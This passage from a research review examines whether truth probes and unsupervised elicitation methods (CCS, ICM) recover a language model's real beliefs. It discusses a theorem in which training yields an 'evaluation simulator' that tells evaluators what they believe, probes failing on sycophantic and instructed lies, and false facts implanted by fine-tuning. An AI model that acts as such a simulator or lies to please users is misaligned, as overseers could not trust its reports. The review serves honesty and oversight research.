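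Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, try to remedy that kind of sensitivity. They give a model the same item under different instructions, find the directions along which its activations change, and remove those directions from a probe. When the question changed from "correct" to "incorrect", this raised the probe's AUROC from 0.650 to 0.802. The removal needs no labels, but they fitted the main probe with labels. One could try the same with speakers by putting each question to all four and removing whatever changes. That might remove speaker identity and the usual answer, but it would leave the liars' world, which is the same whoever speaks.

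### When something else stands out more than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods on more natural distractions. For each mathematics problem, Llama 3.1 8B had to pick the correct one of two solutions, and one solution, chosen at random, had a distracting feature. When that feature was a statement in the prompt that a character agreed with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

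None of the techniques that Canavan and colleagues tried performed well on every test. One test used political statements that differed in both accuracy and leaning. The goal was to sort them by factual correctness, but nearly every method sorted them by leaning. The exception was a group of methods that combined many directions found without labels, but these were unreliable on the other tests, as were probes trained with labels on easier questions.

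CCS and the main-direction method also became much worse at judging solutions when all the solutions used to fit them were correct. A label-free probe fitted to randomly chosen lines of a synthetic corpus may have the same problem if nearly all of the corpus is true, as in the 99 per cent setting of Ravfogel and colleagues.

Canavan and colleagues tested a method that is similar to ICM but needs less compute, not ICM itself. In this method, the model labels some examples and then reads its own labels as it labels more. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) had found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that such methods come close to the published results for ICM. They also had trouble reproducing ICM. On one dataset, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46 per cent, with the settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed.

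Some of ICM's success on common misconceptions may come from leaked information about the correct labels. In that dataset, the contradiction check treats two answers to a question as consistent only if their assigned labels match or differ as the correct labels do. If all the listed answers to a question are false, the check favors giving them the same label, so one obviously wrong answer can reveal that the others are wrong too. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to bring out superhuman knowledge, since some wrong human beliefs are both consistent and salient.

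### What the impossibility result covers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a large class of training methods can't guarantee honesty. In the paper's model, an agent answers questions about the world, and an evaluator rewards the answers it considers most likely to be true. An honest agent gives the answer it believes is most probable, while an "evaluation simulator" gives the answer the evaluator would believe.

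The main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in another situation. It also assumes that training doesn't favour any one of the agents that are equally capable in the training situations. Under these assumptions, training may produce the simulator instead of an honest agent, because the two behave identically as long as the evaluator is right. The theorem doesn't give the probability of this outcome, and an algorithm that happened to favour honest agents would avoid it. Friedl and colleagues further assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which excludes an AI whose concepts have no human equivalent.

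A second theorem concerns an evaluator who does make mistakes in training. Under some technical conditions on the environment, if the agent can learn how the mistakes arise, every agent that performs optimally in all situations is a simulator. If the mistakes are unpredictable noise, honesty may still be the best policy. The distinction between systematic falsehood and random error thus applies to the evaluator as well as to the speakers.

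Neither theorem applies directly to CCS or ICM, because both theorems concern training on an evaluator's feedback about behaviour, whereas CCS reads activations and ICM has no evaluator. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback based on a model's internals as future work. The label-swap argument does apply to both methods when a corpus's two camps mirror each other exactly. Such a corpus and its mirror image produce the same model, so no method that uses only that model can pick the honest camp more than half the time on average.

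### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published results from running CCS or ICM on a model trained from scratch on a mix of reliable and unreliable sources. Ravfogel and colleagues and Joshi and colleagues both used classifiers trained on labels to read truth from their small models. Mallen and colleagues come closest, but their models already had knowledge from pretraining.

The experiment would need a slightly richer generator. CCS requires yes-or-no answers. ICM requires a model that can continue a list of labels, so some passages should consist of one writer's verdicts on a series of claims. The researcher would train small transformers with feedforward layers, which the models need to learn Dora's rule, and vary the liars' errors and the share of text they write. Half of the models would train on text with named speakers and half on unsigned text.

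For each model, the researcher would fit CCS and run ICM from many random starts, and fix the sign with conjunctions or a rule such as one capital per country. Only then would the ground truth come in, to measure agreement with each of the five labelings. Labelled probes for the truth and for the liars' world would show whether the model represents both, because a label-free method can't be blamed for missing something that isn't there. With unsigned text, the analysis above suggests these results:

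| Liars' errors | Share of text by honest writers | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | The truth |
| Shared rule | 80% | Mostly the truth |
| Shared rule | 50% | The truth in half of the runs, the liars' world in the other half |
| Shared rule | 20% | Mostly the liars' world |

The second and fourth rows are the least certain because they assume that the more common world is also more prominent in the activations, which no experiment on such models has measured.

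The third row also serves as a check on the experiment. If the generator draws the true answers and the liars' answers in the same way, a method that finds the truth in clearly more than half of many independently generated corpora must be using information about the right answers that leaked into the choice of questions, the contradiction rules or the generator itself.

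## How far the results hold for models trained on real text

Experiments on synthetic corpora can explain ordinary language models only if real text has the structure that researchers build into the synthetic text. If it does, falsehoods should tend to appear together, and a model should assign a higher probability to false statements when the preceding text contains others. Several groups have tested such predictions on real text or on models trained on it.

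### Do falsehoods appear together?

Ravfogel and colleagues used the dataset from *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) to test whether denied events cluster within articles. Each of the dataset's 112,276 events has a label for whether the text presents it as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened (denied), or something in between. The test used 71,274 events labelled as certain either way, from 2,913 articles, and 2.09 per cent of these were denied. If denied events were scattered at random, both events would be denied in 0.044 per cent of pairs from the same article. The actual figure was 0.090 per cent, about twice as high.

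The effect is small in absolute terms. If one event in an article is denied, the chance that another is also denied rises from 2.1 to 4.3 per cent. In the four-token corpus, by contrast, a false first attribute makes the second almost certainly false. Knowing the status of one event reduces the 0.15 bits needed to record the status of another by only about 0.0003 bits. An article has about 24 events, so the evidence can add up, but a model gains far less from tracking it than in the four-token corpus.

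A bigger problem is that denied events are a poor stand-in for false claims. In one example from the dataset, a driver applied the brakes but was unable to stop in time. Annotators labeled the stop as not having happened, but the sentence may be true. They judged each event from the text alone, so if a report was false but sounded real, they would label its event as certain to have happened. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the texts as news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues took them from Wikipedia for *MAVEN* (2020), so most statements in them are presumably accurate.

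Denied events could cluster for reasons unrelated to reliability. For example, an accurate article about a failed siege will mention several things that never happened. The annotation rules may also have contributed to the clustering. If an event did not happen, annotators had to give the same label to any event marked as its precondition, which spreads the label within an article.

The MAVEN-Fact result therefore shows that accounts of things that didn't happen cluster slightly, but it is hardly evidence that false claims do. A better test would take statements that fact-checkers have rated, group them by author or website, and measure how well the truth of one statement predicts the truth of another in the same group. False claims plausibly cluster, since conspiracy sites publish many of them, but how strongly they cluster in a real training corpus is unknown.

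### What false sentences do to the next answer

Ravfogel and colleagues also moved their experiment from invented tokens to English. They took simple facts from CounterFact, such as which language a person speaks, and made false versions by swapping in another answer of the same type. They then paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, made 99 per cent of the pairs true, and trained small transformers with feedforward layers on these pairs.

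The models again memorised the facts first and separated true from false later. By the end of training, a probe on the last layer could tell true from false almost perfectly, and the models gave the memorised answer a lower probability after a false sentence. The speed of this last change varied most between runs. The experiment shows that the result holds with English wording and a more ordinary architecture. It doesn't test whether real text would produce the same result, because the clustering was built into the pairs.

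Llama-3-8B provides a more independent test, since it learned from real text. Ravfogel and colleagues gave it sentences about the languages people speak and measured the probability of the correct final word. This probability was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering along the truth direction, as described earlier, tended to raise the probability again.

Inference about a speaker could easily produce an effect of this size. In the earlier example with two equally common camps, the chance that the next statement is true is 0.82 after one true statement and 0.18 after one false statement, which is almost the same ratio as the effect here. But the false sentences were also unusual, and a model may become less confident after any surprising text. Testing with sentences that are true but surprising would separate these explanations.

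The order of learning is less clear in a large model. Ravfogel and colleagues tested saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B on statements that followed a context of either true or false statements. The third column below shows how much the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, increased when the context was false. The probe classified contexts as true or false.

| Training step | Statements completed correctly | Added uncertainty after false context | Probe AUROC |
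|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 72.7% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues find some sign of the two phases here, because uncertainty keeps growing after memorisation levels off. But all three measures rise almost together. At step 3,000, the model had reached 28 per cent of its final score on the facts and already 42 per cent of its final added uncertainty. They attribute this to real text continually introducing new facts, so that each fact may go through the two phases at a different time. Tracking individual facts through training would test this.

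### Misconceptions in a 2023 model

Joshi and colleagues tested the persona hypothesis on Alpaca in 2023 with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Their probe predicted from the question alone whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 of about 65 per cent. It did no better than chance when given only the instruction that precedes every question, and it improved as more of the question was included. Adding the finished answer improved it only slightly.

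The probe's accuracy was at most about 70 per cent. Alpaca answered 39 per cent of the test questions truthfully, so always predicting an untruthful answer would be right about 61 per cent of the time. The probe was more accurate on economics than on stereotypes, and in one of the six largest categories it did not beat chance. Joshi and colleagues suggest that there may be many small clusters of truthful sources, a weaker structure than a single truthful persona. They think the probe probably detects the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

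Their second experiment fine-tuned Alpaca on some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on 164 others that shared no facts with them. For comparison, they fine-tuned it on false answers and on two ordinary question sets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. They also tested each version on 83 questions from a separate collection of misconceptions. The table gives the share of truthful answers:

| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Separate collection, human judges |
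|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Learning the tested facts can't explain the rise from 39 to 74 per cent, and the ordinary question sets show that practice at answering questions doesn't explain it either. A fifth of the questions gave nearly the full benefit, which fits the idea that fine-tuning selects a persona the model already has. The improvement also carried over to whole categories that the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning.

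There is a simpler explanation for some of the improvement. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. A model could learn to reject the premise of a question without becoming more truthful in general. TriviaQA and MS MARCO don't control for this. On the separate collection, the improvement was only 5 percentage points, and each figure had a margin of error of more than 10 points. The drop after training on false answers was much larger, at 23.5 points, so untruthfulness carried over to that collection more clearly than truthfulness did.

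### What is true and what sounds true

A model that rejects every doubtful-sounding premise will also reject truths that sound false. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested for this in OLMo3, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints. The prompt contained correctly labeled claims that were obviously true or obviously false (for example, that the Renaissance began in Japan). The model then had to label a surprising truth, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or a common misconception, such as that frogs are reptiles.

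Accuracy on these tests rose and fell repeatedly during training. Wen, Wu and colleagues found such switches in several other tasks. In one, the answers in the prompt happened to go up by one each time, and the model had to do the sum instead of continuing the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, and a single further training step barely changed its behaviour on the new tests, so the switches are not just momentary noise.

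These results complicate the picture from the toy models, in which a truth direction forms and then persists, but they don't directly contradict it. The labelled claims in the prompt fit "true" and "sounds true" equally well, and only the words "True or False?" favour the first. The test therefore measures which of the two concepts a checkpoint applies, and a checkpoint that applies "sounds true" may still represent "true" in its activations. Fitting probes to the same checkpoints would show whether the truth direction appears and disappears during training. Until someone does this, a result from a single checkpoint is weak evidence about a whole training run.

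Wen, Wu and colleagues suggest that general and shallow ways of solving a task compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which one the model uses. Larger models used the general solution more often but still switched between the two on harder tasks.

### Several kinds of truth

In the arithmetic experiment, a probe could transfer between operators only by using the speaker. Large models have other features that a probe could use. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) fitted probes on Llama-3.3-70B to five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. Probes fitted to one kind worked well on the others.

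A probe that succeeds with fiction groups "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which is true only in a novel, with facts about boiling water. It therefore seems to track whether a statement agrees with the relevant texts. That agreement is also all that a toy model can learn about Avelin.

The same probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt asked for a dishonest person's statements, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. A probe that followed literal truth would score close to 0 on the second kind, because the labels are reversed. A score near 0.5 means the instruction disrupted the probe's ability to separate true statements from false ones.

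A probe fitted to all the kinds together did well on every one, so the activations contain a general direction that the narrower probes missed. It is less clear that the model uses this direction. On factual questions put to Llama-3.1-8B, steering along domain-specific directions raised the correct answer's lead over a wrong one by an average of 0.05 in log-probability, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both changes are too small to flip many answers.

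Some of this structure arises after pretraining. Probes fitted to definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on answers changed to please the user in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.62 in the chat version, which was trained further as an assistant. Experiments on toy models that only predict text can't explain that difference, however realistic the corpus.

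### Models trained on invented worlds

Researchers can also train a large model on a false account of the world after it has learned about the real one. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 generated documents that all assumed one false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One set treated 450°F as the standard temperature for baking cakes, instead of 350°F. The documents included supporting details and consequences, so they presented the falsehood much more consistently than a single altered sentence would.

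The model then used the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for an oven, and usually defended it when another model argued against it. Truth probes fitted to unrelated general knowledge mostly classified the false fact as true and the real one as false. The synthetic experiments would lead us to expect this if a truth direction reflects what the corpus presents as true.

The exceptions depended on how much else the model knew. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were fragile. A model trained on that law used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. In a stricter test on Llama-3.1-8B, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts and searched for a direction that would distinguish the false ones. The direction identified most of them, but missed every invented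 event after the model's knowledge cut-off and three of five from before it. It partly tracked how normal a statement seemed, so even the false facts it identified may not have been ones the model disbelieved.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained four copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that described the same tasks but gave AI users a different motive for each copy: helping others, exploiting others, advancing themselves or simply finishing the task. Before this training, they fitted a truth direction to statements about cities and Spanish words, including negated ones, and they later applied it unchanged to all four copies. Along this direction, each copy's activations were further towards "true" for claims that matched its own training documents than for claims that matched the other copies' documents. The effect also held for negated versions of the claims.

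This comparison avoids a problem that Zolfaghari (2026) describes in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on wrong ones. Probes distinguished the two copies' activations almost perfectly, but their accuracy fell to near chance when the questions were paraphrased. Fine-tuning also left a strong trace in the activations regardless of what the data contained. Kumar and colleagues compared different claims within each copy, so a trace that shifts all claims equally would cancel out.

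In the same study, the copies' stated beliefs changed even when documents about exploitative users made up only 1 per cent of the training tokens. Most of the remaining text presumably said nothing about users' motives, so little of it contradicted those documents. The result therefore doesn't show that a falsehood in 1 per cent of the text would be enough to change a model's stated beliefs if the rest of the text contradicted it.

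A probe score also can't distinguish a lasting change from one confined to a single conversation. Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive prompt, without fine-tuning, made the standard probes classify false facts as true, although the model often gave the facts up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to adopt facts supplied in a prompt and found that they abandoned those facts more easily than models trained on documents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that even beliefs instilled by training on documents may be role-play or depend on context.

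### Where toy and real corpora differ

Real text rarely names its source in a single token, so the arithmetic results and the experiments with source tags may apply to it less well than the results from the four-token corpus, which has no source names. In the earlier example with two equal camps and two possible answers, knowing the camp lowers the average loss from 0.69 to 0.33. If the style of a text reveals the camp with only 70 per cent certainty, the loss falls only to 0.64, so a model gains much less from tracking the source.

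Real sources are also reliable about some topics and not others. The finding that a speaker's honesty carries over to a new operator may therefore not hold for them, since it was stable only for speakers with a uniform record. The four-token result may not hold either, because a false statement about medicine may be weak evidence about whether the same author's next statement, on geography, is true. Probe results were uneven across TruthfulQA topics, which suggests that this problem matters in practice.

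On the other hand, most toy worlds lack the logical links between facts found in real text, so they may exaggerate how easily a systematic falsehood can rival the truth. If a tower is in Paris and Paris is in France, the tower is in France, and a liar who changes one of these statements has to change another to stay consistent. The fragility of the false law of gravity supports this objection, but the invented recent events show that the links offer little protection when few other facts depend on a claim. The objection applies less to Krestnikov's experiment, which substituted names in Wikipedia and kept most of the links intact within the false world.

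The small effects are the hardest to extrapolate to larger models. The preference for correct mathematics that Krestnikov reported appeared on the main corpus only at 86 million parameters, and nobody knows whether it grows, fades or reverses in a model several hundred times larger. It is equally uncertain when the truth direction would emerge in a large model. A toy model can memorise all the facts in its corpus in a few minutes and then has only to learn which examples are reliable, whereas a large model is still learning new facts when its training ends.
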